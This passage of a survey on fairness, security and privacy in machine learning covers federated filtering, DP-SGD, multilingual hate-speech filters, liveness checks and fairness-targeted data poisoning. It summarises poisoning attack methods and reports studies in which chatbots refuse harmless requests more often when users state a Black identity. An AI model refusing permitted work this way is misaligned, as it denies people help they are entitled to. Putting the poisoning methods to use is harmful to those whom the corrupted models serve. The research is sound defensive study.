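| FUSE | 0.2% | 98.7% | 9.7% | 85.7% |

FUSE uses 20 trusted examples per category to work out what update each category would produce. An honest update should be roughly a mixture of these, and the fairness weighting should change only its overall size. FUSE first rejects updates whose size is implausible even after allowing for the weighting, then rejects those that don't closely match any mixture. The results suggest that much of the unfairness comes from judging updates by size, which the fairness method increases.

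FUSE has weaknesses too. Under one attack on the news articles, it rejected 68% of the highest-loss honest updates and none of the malicious ones. It also requires the developer to set a limit on how many updates it may reject. In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers kept this limit at four but removed all the attackers. Accuracy barely changed, but FUSE rejected updates from honest devices instead. In the worst case, the share of the honest devices' fairness weighting that remained after filtering fell from 84% to 61%. A developer who overestimates the number of attackers therefore makes the model less fair and can't detect this from its accuracy.

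These devices were simulated and differed in their mix of categories, so a high loss does not indicate membership in any group of people. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues studied rare groups directly in simulated federated learning and report that filtering by median or trimmed average harmed those groups too.

### Giving each device its own model

One reply is that the conflict arises from making everyone share a single model. In 2021, Tian Li and colleagues proposed Ditto, a method in which each device also trains a personal model. If $w$ is the shared model and $F_k$ is the loss on device $k$'s own data, the device looks for the personal model $v_k$ that minimises

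$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|v_k - w\|^2$$

The second term penalises the personal model for moving away from the shared one. When $\lambda$ is zero, the device learns only from its own data, and when $\lambda$ is very large, it effectively uses the shared model. With a moderate $\lambda$, the dialect speaker's phone can adapt to its owner even if the server ignored its update, and it can move away from a shared model that an attacker has damaged. Li and colleagues argued that fairness and robustness compete in a single shared model, and reported that personal models improved both.

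In their work, fairness means similar performance across devices, which is not always the same as fairness between groups of people. If a hospital takes part as one device and few of its patients belong to a minority, a model personalised to the hospital may still serve those patients badly. A device with little data must also rely heavily on the shared model, so personalisation helps it less.

### Hiding one person among the rest

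Deleting unusual records is also a poor way to protect privacy. Membership inference works best on records that a model has memorised, and these are often outliers. Duddu and colleagues note that once a developer deletes them and retrains the model, it memorises other records, which then become easier to identify.

Differential privacy protects every record at once. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one person's record, and let $M$ be a training method that involves some randomness. The method is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible trained models,

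$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \ \le\ e^{\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta_{\text{DP}}$$

A smaller privacy budget $\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}$ gives stronger privacy, and $\delta_{\text{DP}}$ is a very small allowance for failure. The privacy budget is unrelated to the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ in attacks on inputs. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a record was in the training data. Ignoring $\delta_{\text{DP}}$, a privacy budget of 1 means that the trained model can make the attacker at most 73% sure that the record was there. With a budget of 5, the limit is 99.3%, which guarantees very little, though real attacks may fall well short of that limit.

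The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. At each step, the developer takes a batch $B$ of examples and calculates the gradient $g_i$ of the loss on each one. The developer then shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, averages the results and adds random noise. Cresswell gives the update in this form, where $\theta_t$ stands for the model's parameters at step $t$:

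$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\left[\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \frac{\sigma C}{|B|}\,\xi\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\xi$ is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets how much noise the developer adds. Clipping shortens the gradients to limit how much any one example can change the model, and the noise then hides that change.

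### Why clipping affects groups unequally

An example that the model gets badly wrong usually has a large gradient, so in ordinary training it has more influence on the next step. A high loss therefore partly makes up for a small group's low numbers, but clipping removes that advantage.

Suppose a batch has 95 majority examples with gradients of length 0.5 and 5 minority examples with gradients of length 8. For simplicity, assume each group pushes a single parameter in its own direction, so the lengths within a group add up. Without clipping, the majority's gradients total 47.5 and the minority's total 40. Clipping at $C = 1$ leaves the majority's total unchanged but reduces the minority's to 5.

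The developer can raise $C$, but the noise grows with it. In all the figures below, $\sigma$ is 1, so the privacy guarantee stays the same.

| Clipping limit | Minority's share of the total push | Noise compared with the majority's push | Noise compared with the minority's push |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C = 1$ | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| $C = 2$ | 17% | 4% | 20% |
| $C = 8$ | 46% | 17% | 20% |

A low limit on how much each example can affect training keeps the noise small for the majority by suppressing the minority's influence. Raising the limit restores that influence but makes training noisier for everyone. Two developers who choose different limits could therefore offer the same privacy guarantee and treat the minority quite differently.

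The amount of noise relative to a group's push depends on both the group's size and the privacy level. With $C = 1$, doubling the number of minority examples in the batch would halve the minority's relative noise from 20% to 10%. Doubling $\sigma$ instead, to strengthen privacy, would raise it to 40% for the minority but only 4% for the majority.

### What experiments have found

In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found that DP-SGD lowered accuracy most for under-represented classes and groups. For example, a model that classified faces by gender was much less accurate on Black faces than on white ones, and the gap was wider with DP-SGD than with ordinary training.

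Later work has mostly supported this finding for DP-SGD. Duddu and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with smaller privacy budgets and varies with the design of the network. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, 2025) cites evidence that the gap can appear even when the privacy guarantee is loose and the groups are nearly equal in size. A group can therefore be at risk without being small. If it is harder to classify, it can have longer gradients and lose more to clipping.

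The effect of privacy on fairness can look different when researchers measure decisions instead of accuracy. In *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, Naidu (2026) trained models with DP-SGD at several privacy budgets and repeated each experiment 50 times. On Adult Income, a standard dataset for predicting who earns a high income, the gap between racial groups in the rate of favourable predictions was smallest at budgets of 5 and 10, and larger with no privacy protection. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the gap hardly changed with the budget.

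These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because the gap between groups in decisions can shrink while the gap in accuracy grows. If noise makes a model less accurate, the model might give both groups fewer favourable predictions, which would bring their rates closer together without serving either group better. At a privacy budget of 0.1, the noise pushes models towards near-random predictions.

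Naidu also asks which groups bear the privacy risk that remains. The proposed measure divides a group's rate of favourable predictions by its overfitting gap, the difference between the model's accuracy on that group's training records and on new ones. A larger gap suggests the model has memorised more about the group, which makes membership inference easier. A group with a 30% rate and a 2-point gap has a ratio of 15. Another group with a 20% rate and a 1-point gap has a ratio of 20, so it gets a lower rate of favourable predictions but a higher rate relative to its risk.

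On Adult Income, this measure was most equal across groups with no differential privacy, the opposite of what the gap in predictions suggested. On COMPAS, where a positive prediction is harmful, African Americans had worse outcomes and greater exposure to membership inference. Naidu acknowledges that compensating groups for privacy risk is one ethical position among several. The measurements still show that a single privacy budget for everyone can leave some groups more exposed than others.

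The privacy budget and the fairness measure both affect the result, so *FAIRPLAI* (Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) proposes training many models with different budgets and limits on unfairness. The people responsible for the system then compare the models and choose one. Sanchez and colleagues report that this produced smaller disparities than automated methods while keeping strong privacy protection.

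### Where privacy can reduce unfairness

A different form of privacy, called local differential privacy, can help fairness. People randomise their data before anyone collects it. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh study the case where people randomise only a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender. With two groups and a privacy budget of 1, each person reports their true group with 73% probability and the other group otherwise.

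Suppose two groups are equally large, and 60% of one and 40% of the other have favourable labels in the training data. Randomising the group attribute reduces the gap between the reported groups from 20 points to about 9, so the reported group is less useful to a model for predicting the label. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh prove that, for classifiers with the best possible trade-off between accuracy and discrimination, reducing the gap in the data also reduces unfairness in the classifier's decisions. They also design better ways to randomise the attribute, and report accuracy close to that of models trained without privacy protection.

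Stronger privacy tends to improve fairness in this setting but reduce it under DP-SGD. This is because randomising one attribute leaves the rest of each record intact and clips no gradients, so the model can still learn from unusual examples. However, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh cite an earlier analysis showing that simple randomisation can also increase unfairness, depending on the data and the privacy level. Randomising one attribute also protects privacy less than DP-SGD does, because it hides which group a person belongs to but not whether their record was in the training data.

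## Filters, identity checks and restricted access in deployed systems

Adversarial training, outlier removal and differential privacy affect people indirectly, through the trained model. Deployed systems also use precautions that act on people directly. A filter blocks their message, a camera check rejects their face, or a company asks for proof of identity before letting them use a powerful model. Each precaution stops some attackers but also some legitimate users, and it may wrongly stop more people in some groups than in others.

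The invented figures below show how a small difference in error rates adds up when a filter serves two groups of unequal size.

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Share wrongly blocked | 1% | 3% |
| Requests wrongly blocked | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| **Share of all legitimate requests** | **90%** | **10%** |
| **Share of all wrongful blocks** | **75%** | **25%** |

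The filter wrongly blocks 1.2% of legitimate requests overall, which is close to the rate for the larger group but well below the rate for the smaller one. The difference also adds up over repeated requests. If the errors were independent, someone in the larger group who sent 50 legitimate requests would have about a 40% chance of at least one wrongful block, compared with 78% for someone in the smaller group.

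A developer who tracks only the total number of wrongful blocks may make the imbalance worse. Cutting the larger group's rate from 1% to 0.75% prevents 2,250 wrongful blocks, more than the 2,000 prevented by cutting the smaller group's rate from 3% to 1%. But the first change raises the smaller group's share of wrongful blocks from 25% to 31%.

### Dialect in content filters

Online platforms use filters to find hate speech and abuse among far more posts than people could read. Developers usually train these filters on posts that annotators have labelled as offensive or harmless, so the filters also learn the annotators' mistakes.

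The best-known evidence of bias concerns African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) showed that models trained on widely used datasets were up to two times more likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in this dialect or written by people who identified themselves as African American. Annotators who were told a tweet's dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Some of the error therefore came from the labels, and any training method would have reproduced it.

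Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found racial bias in all of them. They warned that filters using such classifiers may discriminate against the groups most often targeted by abuse. For example, a filter that a platform introduced partly to protect Black users could remove their ordinary posts.

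### Five filters in eleven languages

Newer filters are often guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a message is harmful. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) compared three guard models with a list of offensive words and an older kind of classifier. The comparison used published test cases in eleven languages, which native speakers had written or checked. Some cases were harmless but resembled hate speech, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults.

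The table gives results for the word list and the two larger guard models in five of the languages. "Flagged" is the share of harmless cases that a system marked as harmful, and "missed" is the share of hateful cases that it let through.

| Language | Word list: flagged | Word list: missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: missed | PolyGuard: flagged | PolyGuard: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
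| English | 52.7% | 60.7% | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 36.5% | 62.9% | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Polish | 13.6% | 85.0% | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 4.3% | 100% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.0% | 100% | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The word list's errors depended mostly on how many words it contained for each language. It wrongly flagged more than half the harmless English cases, while in Arabic it flagged very little and missed all the hate speech.

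Qwen3Guard's results show why counting only wrongful blocks is misleading. The model flagged harmless text less often in Hindi than in any other language tested, so an audit of wrongful blocks alone would rank Hindi speakers as the best treated. But the model also missed 77% of hateful text in Hindi, compared with about 9% in English.

A different cut-off would not solve this. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often each system gave a hateful case a higher score than a harmless one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Qwen3Guard's rate was 84% in English but only 59% in Arabic and 54% in Hindi. In Hindi, a stricter cut-off would catch more hateful cases, but it would also flag harmless ones at almost the same rate.

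The gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew with model size. Between the smallest Qwen3Guard and the 8-billion-parameter version, the average score rose from 65% to 81% in nine languages but barely moved in Arabic and Hindi.

Part of any such gap is due to chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a filter's true error rate were 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 cases per language would still show a gap of about 9 points, on average, between the best and worst languages. The differences in missed hate speech are much too large for chance to explain. The harmless cases were deliberately difficult, so how often the filters flagged them does not show how much ordinary conversation a filter would block. The guard models were designed to check requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that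 builds its own safety systems.

Sabadin and colleagues argue that filters both wrongly flag messages and miss hate because they classify messages by their words instead of by what the messages do. They expect a filter trained to recognise acts, such as isolating or threatening someone, would work more evenly across languages. They have not tested this, because suitable test cases do not yet exist for harms such as grooming and scams.

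### Refusals and stated identity

Chatbots also filter requests by refusing some of them. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether refusals depend on what users say about themselves or on how they write. They asked two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, for a one-sentence continuation of each of 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia. Some versions of the request began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others left this out and gave the instruction in African American or Singaporean English.

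Refusals increased when the user said he was Black, although the task was the same. Writing in dialect did not increase refusals, but the answers were less sanitised, especially on politics and religion, so dialect speakers may have been more exposed to hostile content. Haq and Saldías wrote the dialect instructions with help from a language model and checked them against linguistic guidelines, so they tested a few recognisable markers of dialect rather than natural writing.

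*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of several models, also found that mentioning an identity group can be enough to make a model refuse a harmless prompt. Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024, refused 2.8% of the prompts in an entirely harmless set. Once adjusted for how often each group appeared in toxic prompts, refusal rates differed between groups by at most 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for another model, Teuken. These differences are much smaller than those between languages and would matter mainly to people who use a chatbot often.

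The effect of dialect varies between models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) asked models to rate people's traits from their tweets. Llama-3.1-8B refused 42% of requests in African American English and 39% in standard American English. Additional training for fairness reduced these rates to 5.46% and 2.85%. The gap stayed at about 3 percentage points, but requests in African American English went from 1.1 to 1.9 times as likely to be refused. Two other models refused almost nothing. Many of Llama's refusals may have been appropriate, since it usually objected to profiling or judging individuals.

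Measurements of refusal are less reliable when a model partly answers. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that both the rate and the length of refusals varied with the demographic group. Its automated grader scored 98.4% on a combined measure of precision and completeness for outright refusals, but only 55.9% for partial ones. A study that counts only outright refusals may therefore miss users who get a vague or heavily qualified answer.

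### Correcting a filter without switching it off

One approach is to reduce the bias during training. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxic posts while relying less on signs of African American English. They report that this substantially reduced false positives for the dialect, with very little effect on hate speech detection. Most of the unfairness in that case was therefore not necessary for security.

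Building filters for languages with little training data may require new data. *AfriGuard* (2026), which introduces a safety dataset for African languages, found that specialised guard models performed worse than general-purpose language models because they either refused too much or missed harm. Training on the new data produced efficient filters for these languages. But including a language in the training data is not enough. PolyGuard was trained on Arabic and Hindi, and it still ranked hateful and harmless cases in those languages little better than chance.

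Developers can also set a separate cut-off for each language. The older classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested gave a typical harmless case a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, and flagged anything above 0.5, so it wrongly flagged more harmless text in Portuguese and missed more hate in French. Separate cut-offs would make the error rates more equal between the two languages, but they would not make the classifier better at telling hate from harmless text in either one.

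Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but only for people who file them. In the invented example at the start of this section, suppose appeals reverse half of the wrongful blocks in the larger group but only a fifth in the smaller group, perhaps because the appeal form is not in their language. Both groups then have fewer wrongful blocks, but the smaller group's share of those that remain rises from 25% to 35%. Appeals are also harder to write when a company withholds its reasons to avoid helping attackers.

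Making a filter less sensitive also harms the same groups. Sabadin and colleagues cite an independent assessment, commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. For people targeted by such incitement, a filter that misses threats can be more dangerous than one that blocks too many posts. The fairest setting therefore depends on both kinds of error and on how much harm each does.

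### Masks, photographs and real faces

When a bank lets customers open accounts with a selfie, an impostor may hold up a photograph, play a video or wear a mask of someone else's face. Liveness detection is meant to catch this. Active systems ask the user to do something in front of the camera, while passive ones judge only a photograph or short video. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) describes the two error rates that testers measure, the share of attacks a system accepts and the share of genuine users it rejects. It also notes that most public datasets for this task lack demographic information, so researchers cannot use them to check fairness.

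The US Department of Homeland Security tested 6 active and 15 passive liveness detection systems with 661 volunteers. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, the clearest difference was by age. Older users had significantly higher rates of wrongful rejection in 10 of the 12 combinations tested for active systems. Differences by gender, race and skin tone were not consistent, though one or two of the passive systems performed significantly differently for each demographic group. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports error rates for active systems of 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for people aged 46 and older.

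A plausible reason is that active systems require users to follow instructions on a phone. If so, clearer instructions or more time might help older users more than a new model would.

The department ran a follow-up test in 2025 with 18 systems. Paravision, which supplied the best-performing passive system, says some active systems again had higher error rates among older users. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the twelve passive systems met the test's requirement for accepting genuine users, but only Paravision's met the requirement for stopping attacks. Paravision's system wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and accepted 1.7% of attacks. At least one system therefore kept both error rates low on average, but these averages do not show how each group fared.

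Liveness detection is one step in an identity check. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) tested five complete products, which also compared the selfie with an identity document. The 3,991 participants used their own phones, and the researchers counted how often each product rejected a genuine person.

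The products' average rates of wrongful rejection ranged from 10.5% to 53.1%. One product, with an average of 15.8%, wrongly rejected Black participants and those with darker skin significantly more often than its average. Another, with an average of 14.6%, wrongly rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants significantly less often. The most accurate product had no significant differences, but the test counted a group's rate as different only if it was below 6% or above 15%. "Equitable" here means that the researchers detected no disparity, so some groups could still be rejected noticeably more often than others. The study also did not separate errors in the liveness check from errors in other steps, such as reading the document.

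Results from 2026 suggest that the problem is concentrated in certain products. The follow-up tested 16 systems that match selfies to documents. According to Biometric Update, a couple of vendors' systems failed to extract the photograph from the document more often for some demographic groups than for others, while most vendors had low failure rates for all groups.

### A group missing from the training data

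In *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026) tested how liveness detectors perform on a group absent from the training data. They trained the detectors on African and East Asian faces and also tested them on Central Asian faces.

| Model | Genuine African faces rejected | Genuine East Asian faces rejected | Genuine Central Asian faces rejected |
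|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.38% | 0.18% | 10.44% |
| DeiT-S | 0.73% | 0.47% | 2.89% |

ResNet18 rejected about one in ten genuine images from the group it had not seen. DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, did much better on that group but slightly worse on the other two. Ntung and colleagues suggest that ResNet18 relies more on local skin texture, which differs between groups, while DeiT-S relies more on the overall structure of the face. They acknowledge that DeiT-S's pretraining may also have helped. All the images came from one dataset.

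Much of ResNet18's error on Central Asian faces seems to come from where its cut-off was set. The model accepted none of the 1,793 attacks in that test but rejected 3,131 genuine images. At the cut-off where both error rates are equal, at about 1.9%, it would accept about 34 attacks and reject about 570 genuine images. But to find that cut-off, a developer would need data from the group left out of training.

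### One cut-off or several

*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) explains that face recognition systems with a single cut-off can have different error rates for different groups, because the groups' scores are distributed differently. Setting a cut-off for each group can reduce the gap. Ntung and colleagues cite an earlier liveness detector whose hand-designed features measured fine patterns of light and dark in the skin. Separate cut-offs, combined with image adjustments for darker skin, reduced the difference in accuracy between African and East Asian faces from 3.07 points to 0.75.

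Separate cut-offs can also reduce one type of error while increasing the other. Suppose a liveness detector gives genuine users an average score of 4 in group A and 3.5 in group B, while attacks on either group average 0. The standard deviation is 1 in every case, and the detector accepts any score above the cut-off.

| | Group A, cut-off 2 | Group B, cut-off 2 | Group B, cut-off 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
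| Genuine users rejected | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Attacks accepted | 2.3% | 2.3% | 6.7% |

Lowering the cut-off for group B gives its members the same chance of wrongful rejection as group A, but makes it almost three times as likely that an attack using one of their faces will succeed. Only a detector that is better at telling genuine faces from attacks in group B can equalise both error rates without making group A worse off.

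Group cut-offs are also difficult to use in practice because, as *Automatic Face Understanding* (2021) points out, the system must know each person's group in advance. A bank would have to ask customers for their race or guess it from their faces, and if it guessed wrong, it would apply the wrong cut-off.

Offering another way to prove identity avoids this problem, but Fatima and colleagues note that the alternatives to remote checks are often less convenient, such as visiting an office, or more open to fraud, such as giving a name, birth date and social security number. An office visit helps someone whom the remote check wrongly rejects, but it is harder for people who live far away or cannot take time off work.

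### Vetted access to cyber capabilities

The third precaution is to restrict who may use a model. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them, and the two may submit identical requests. A filter based only on the request must therefore either block some defenders or let some attackers through.

OpenAI's response is a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the principle that advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly, but access should increase with trust, validation and safeguards. The programme began in February 2026 with automated identity verification for individuals. In April, OpenAI began expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI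 expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

Individuals can apply by verifying their identity, and companies can request access for a team. People already in the programme can reach higher tiers by giving further proof that they are legitimate defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Only users in the highest tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the model that refuses less security work, according to *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026). It can, for example, help a specialist analyse a compiled program for malware without the source code. TestingCatalog reports that the most permissive tier was at first open only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

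Vetting wrongly excludes some legitimate defenders. They can still use the standard model, but it refuses more of their requests. An employee of a large security company can probably prove their role easily, but it may be harder for a student, a volunteer who maintains free software, or a researcher in a country whose identity documents the checking service does not recognise.

This concern is plausible, but unlike the disparities in hate speech filters and face checks, it has not been measured. The closest measurements come from identity checks in general. If a vetting scheme used a check as accurate as the best product in the study by Fatima and colleagues, it would reject about one in ten genuine applicants before anyone considered their qualifications. To find out whether vetting is unfair, a company would need to record how many legitimate applicants it turns away, from which countries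 and kinds of work, and how many get in on appeal.

Restricting access can also protect people who do not have it. A small hospital is unlikely to apply for a specialised cyber model, but it benefits if a vetted researcher finds a flaw in its software before an attacker does. OpenAI's first participants included open-source security teams and vulnerability researchers as well as large enterprises, which could spread that benefit more widely. But if few vetted defenders examine programs used mainly in poorer countries, people there could be excluded from the model and also get less protection from those who can use it.

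## The case that fairness and openness weaken security

Fairness and openness can also weaken security. To make a model fairer, developers often move its decision boundary or give small groups more influence over training, and either change can help an attacker. Openness carries a similar risk, because information that lets users check a system may also help someone copy or evade it.

### Moving the boundary for equal errors

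In the earlier example with cats and cars, adversarial training moved the threshold from −0.34 to +0.24, which protected cars at the expense of cats. A developer who wants equal error rates would move it the other way. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, prove this for two equally common classes that form bell-shaped clouds, treating each class as a group. If the compact class has average $\mu_-$ and standard deviation 1, and the other has average $\mu_+$ and standard deviation $K$, the errors are equal at

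$$\theta_{\text{fair}} = \mu_- + \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{K+1}$$

Cars average −2, and cats average +2 with a standard deviation of 2, so the fair threshold is −2 + 4/3, or about −0.67. As before, the attacker can shift any score by 1.

| Threshold | Standard error, cats | Standard error, cars | Robust error, cats | Robust error, cars | Average robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.67 (equal errors) | 9% | 9% | 20% | 37% | 29% |
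| −0.34 (ordinary training) | 12% | 5% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| +0.24 (adversarial training) | 19% | 1% | 35% | 11% | 23% |

Cars are tightly packed, so moving the threshold towards them brings many cars within the attacker's reach and takes fewer cats out of it. Tran and colleagues explain the added vulnerability by the average distance between examples and the threshold. They prove that this distance is shorter at the fair threshold than at any other threshold between the two class averages. In this example, however, the average distance barely changes, from 2.14 to 2.13. The more important figure is how many correctly classified examples an attacker can push across the threshold, which rises from 17% to 19%.

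The fairness measure makes cars easier to attack and cats, the class it was meant to help, harder to attack. This differs from Cresswell's warning that giving underrepresented groups more influence can make those same groups easier to attack. Equalizing the classes' error rates without an attacker creates a 17-point gap between them under attack, whereas the ordinary threshold left almost no gap. The conflict depends on the classes having different spreads. If both were equally spread out, the ordinary threshold would already give equal errors.

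### The image experiments

Tran and colleagues tested neural networks on photographs of faces, pictures of clothing and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The face networks predicted either a person's ethnic category or their age band. The categories also served as the groups, so a "fair" network was one that was equally accurate for each category. To encourage this, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss:

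$$L(D) + \lambda \sum_a \big|L(D_a) - L(D)\big|$$

Here $L(D)$ is the average loss on all the data, $L(D_a)$ is the average loss on group $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. As $\lambda$ rose, the gaps between groups narrowed, but standard error generally rose and the distance to the boundary fell.

The researchers also attacked the networks and measured boundary error, the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly until an attacker alters them. Boundary error was up to 9% higher in the fair networks than in ordinary ones. This is a relative increase, according to the paper, so a boundary error of 20% would rise to about 22% at most. A second fairness method, which gives more weight to groups with high losses, had a similar effect.

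These attacks are better evidence than the measured distances. The exact distance to a neural network's boundary is hard to calculate, so Tran and colleagues instead used the gap between the network's two highest outputs. That gap partly reflects confidence, and Shah and colleagues' audit found that networks with very different confidence margins could resist attacks about equally well.

The proposed remedy is to limit how much any one mistake can count. Suppose two groups have 100 examples each, and the model gets five wrong in each group. In one group, the mistakes are severe and each has a loss of 9. In the other, they are marginal and each has a loss of 1. Ignoring the correct answers, the average losses are 0.45 and 0.05, so the penalty moves the boundary to help the first group even though the error rates are already equal. Tran and colleagues replace the usual loss with the ramp loss,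 which never exceeds 1:

$$\ell_{\text{ramp}} = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1 - y f(x))\big)$$

Both groups then have an average loss of 0.05, so the penalty does not move the boundary. The researchers report that networks trained this way were fairer and more robust in the vast majority of cases. Some of the conflict therefore comes from using average loss as a stand-in for the error rate. The conflict in the cat and car example would remain, because it comes from the error rates themselves.

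### Poisoned records in a small group

Giving a small group more weight also gives more weight to any poisoned records in it. Suppose a training set has 900 records from a majority and 100 from a minority, and an attacker adds 50 more, falsely labeled as coming from the minority. If every record counts equally, the attacker controls about 5% of the total weight. If the developer gives each group half the weight, the attacker controls a third of the minority's half, or about 17% of the total.

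*On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested this on simple classifiers trained under a form of equalised odds, which limited the gap between groups in each type of error. The groups were Black and white defendants in the COMPAS dataset, and men and women in the Adult dataset. The attacker added poisoned records equal to 10% of the clean data. In the weaker attack, the attacker could only choose which genuine records to add. In the stronger one, the attacker could also reverse their labels.

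For each candidate record, the attacker calculates how badly the current model fits it and how much copies of it would widen the gap between groups. The attacker adds the record with the highest weighted sum of the two, updates the model and repeats. The table gives accuracy on clean test data. Where the researchers tried several versions of an attack, it shows the most damaging one.

| | No fairness constraint | Gap of at most 10 points in training | Gap of at most 1 point in training |
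|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no poison | 93.7% | 94.0% | 93.5% |
| COMPAS, attacker chooses records | 87.6% | 80.6% | 73.1% |
| COMPAS, attacker also changes labels | 84.8% | 76.3% | 71.0% |
| Adult, no poison | 94.3% | 94.3% | 93.8% |
| Adult, attacker chooses records | 94.0% | 92.3% | 91.7% |
| Adult, attacker also changes labels | 89.3% | 85.5% | 80.9% |

The poison did more damage under stricter constraints. On Adult, the last figure is no better than the roughly 81% accuracy of giving everyone the most common answer. Chang and colleagues found that the ordinary COMPAS model misclassified almost all the poisoned records, in effect ignoring them. The constrained model fitted more of them, which made it less accurate on honest records.

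The most effective attack on COMPAS put most of its poisoned records in the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the rarer label. The fairness-constrained model lost the most accuracy on white defendants, because it had to lower their accuracy to match the poisoned group's. The attack also made that model less fair, raising its largest error gap on test data from 6 points to 37, while the ordinary model's gap rose only from 21 to 26.

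The researchers' data preparation probably made the COMPAS attack stronger. They removed the 40% of records that a trial model fitted worst, which cut the smallest subgroup from about 17% of the data to 7%. That left about 150 honest records in the subgroup, and the attacker could add about 210. The attacker also had the clean training data and knew how the developer would train the model. Part of the accuracy loss occurred even when the added records were chosen at random. Random records from the attacker's pool, which included the ones that the trial model fitted poorly, lowered the accuracy of the strictest model in the table from 93.5% to 89.2%.

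A developer could try to filter out poisoned records, but the experiments on outlier removal showed that a filter may delete honest minority records about as often as poisoned ones. The fairness constraint would then give even more weight to the few minority records that remain.

### Attacks that aim for unfairness

Chang and colleagues' attacker uses the fairness constraint to make the model less accurate. Other attackers may want to make the model unfair. For example, someone might poison a competitor's lending model so that it breaks discrimination law. In 2020, David Solans, Battista Biggio and Carlos Castillo designed poisoned data that made a classifier treat groups differently. Their attack worked even when they could not see inside the real model and had to design the data on a substitute.

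Ninareh Mehrabi and colleagues described two more such attacks in 2021. One places poisoned records near those of chosen people, so the model learns the wrong answer for people like them. The other makes the model's decisions depend more on a sensitive attribute such as gender.

These attacks do not require a fairness constraint, so they are not a reason to avoid one. But developers should measure fairness as part of security, because an attacker could make a model treat a small group much worse while barely changing its overall accuracy. Developers need trustworthy data for that check. Chang and colleagues' constrained models met their fairness limits on the poisoned training data and violated them only on clean test data.

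### Memorising the smallest groups

Fairness constraints can also make membership inference easier. A model that has to perform equally well on a group with few records may memorise those records instead of learning a pattern that also works for new people. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (Chang and Shokri, 2020) tests this on artificial data in which the smallest subgroup had about 25 training records. It compares ordinary neural networks with networks whose errors were equalised across groups, either during training or by adjusting the finished model's decisions.

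| | Smallest subgroup: accuracy on training records | Smallest subgroup: accuracy on new records | Smallest subgroup: accuracy of membership inference | Comparison subgroup: accuracy on new records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 52.2% | 39.1% | 63.9% | 84.7% |
| Constraint during training | 80.1% | 49.2% | 68.8% | 79.2% |
| Decisions adjusted afterwards | 48.4% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 47.9% |

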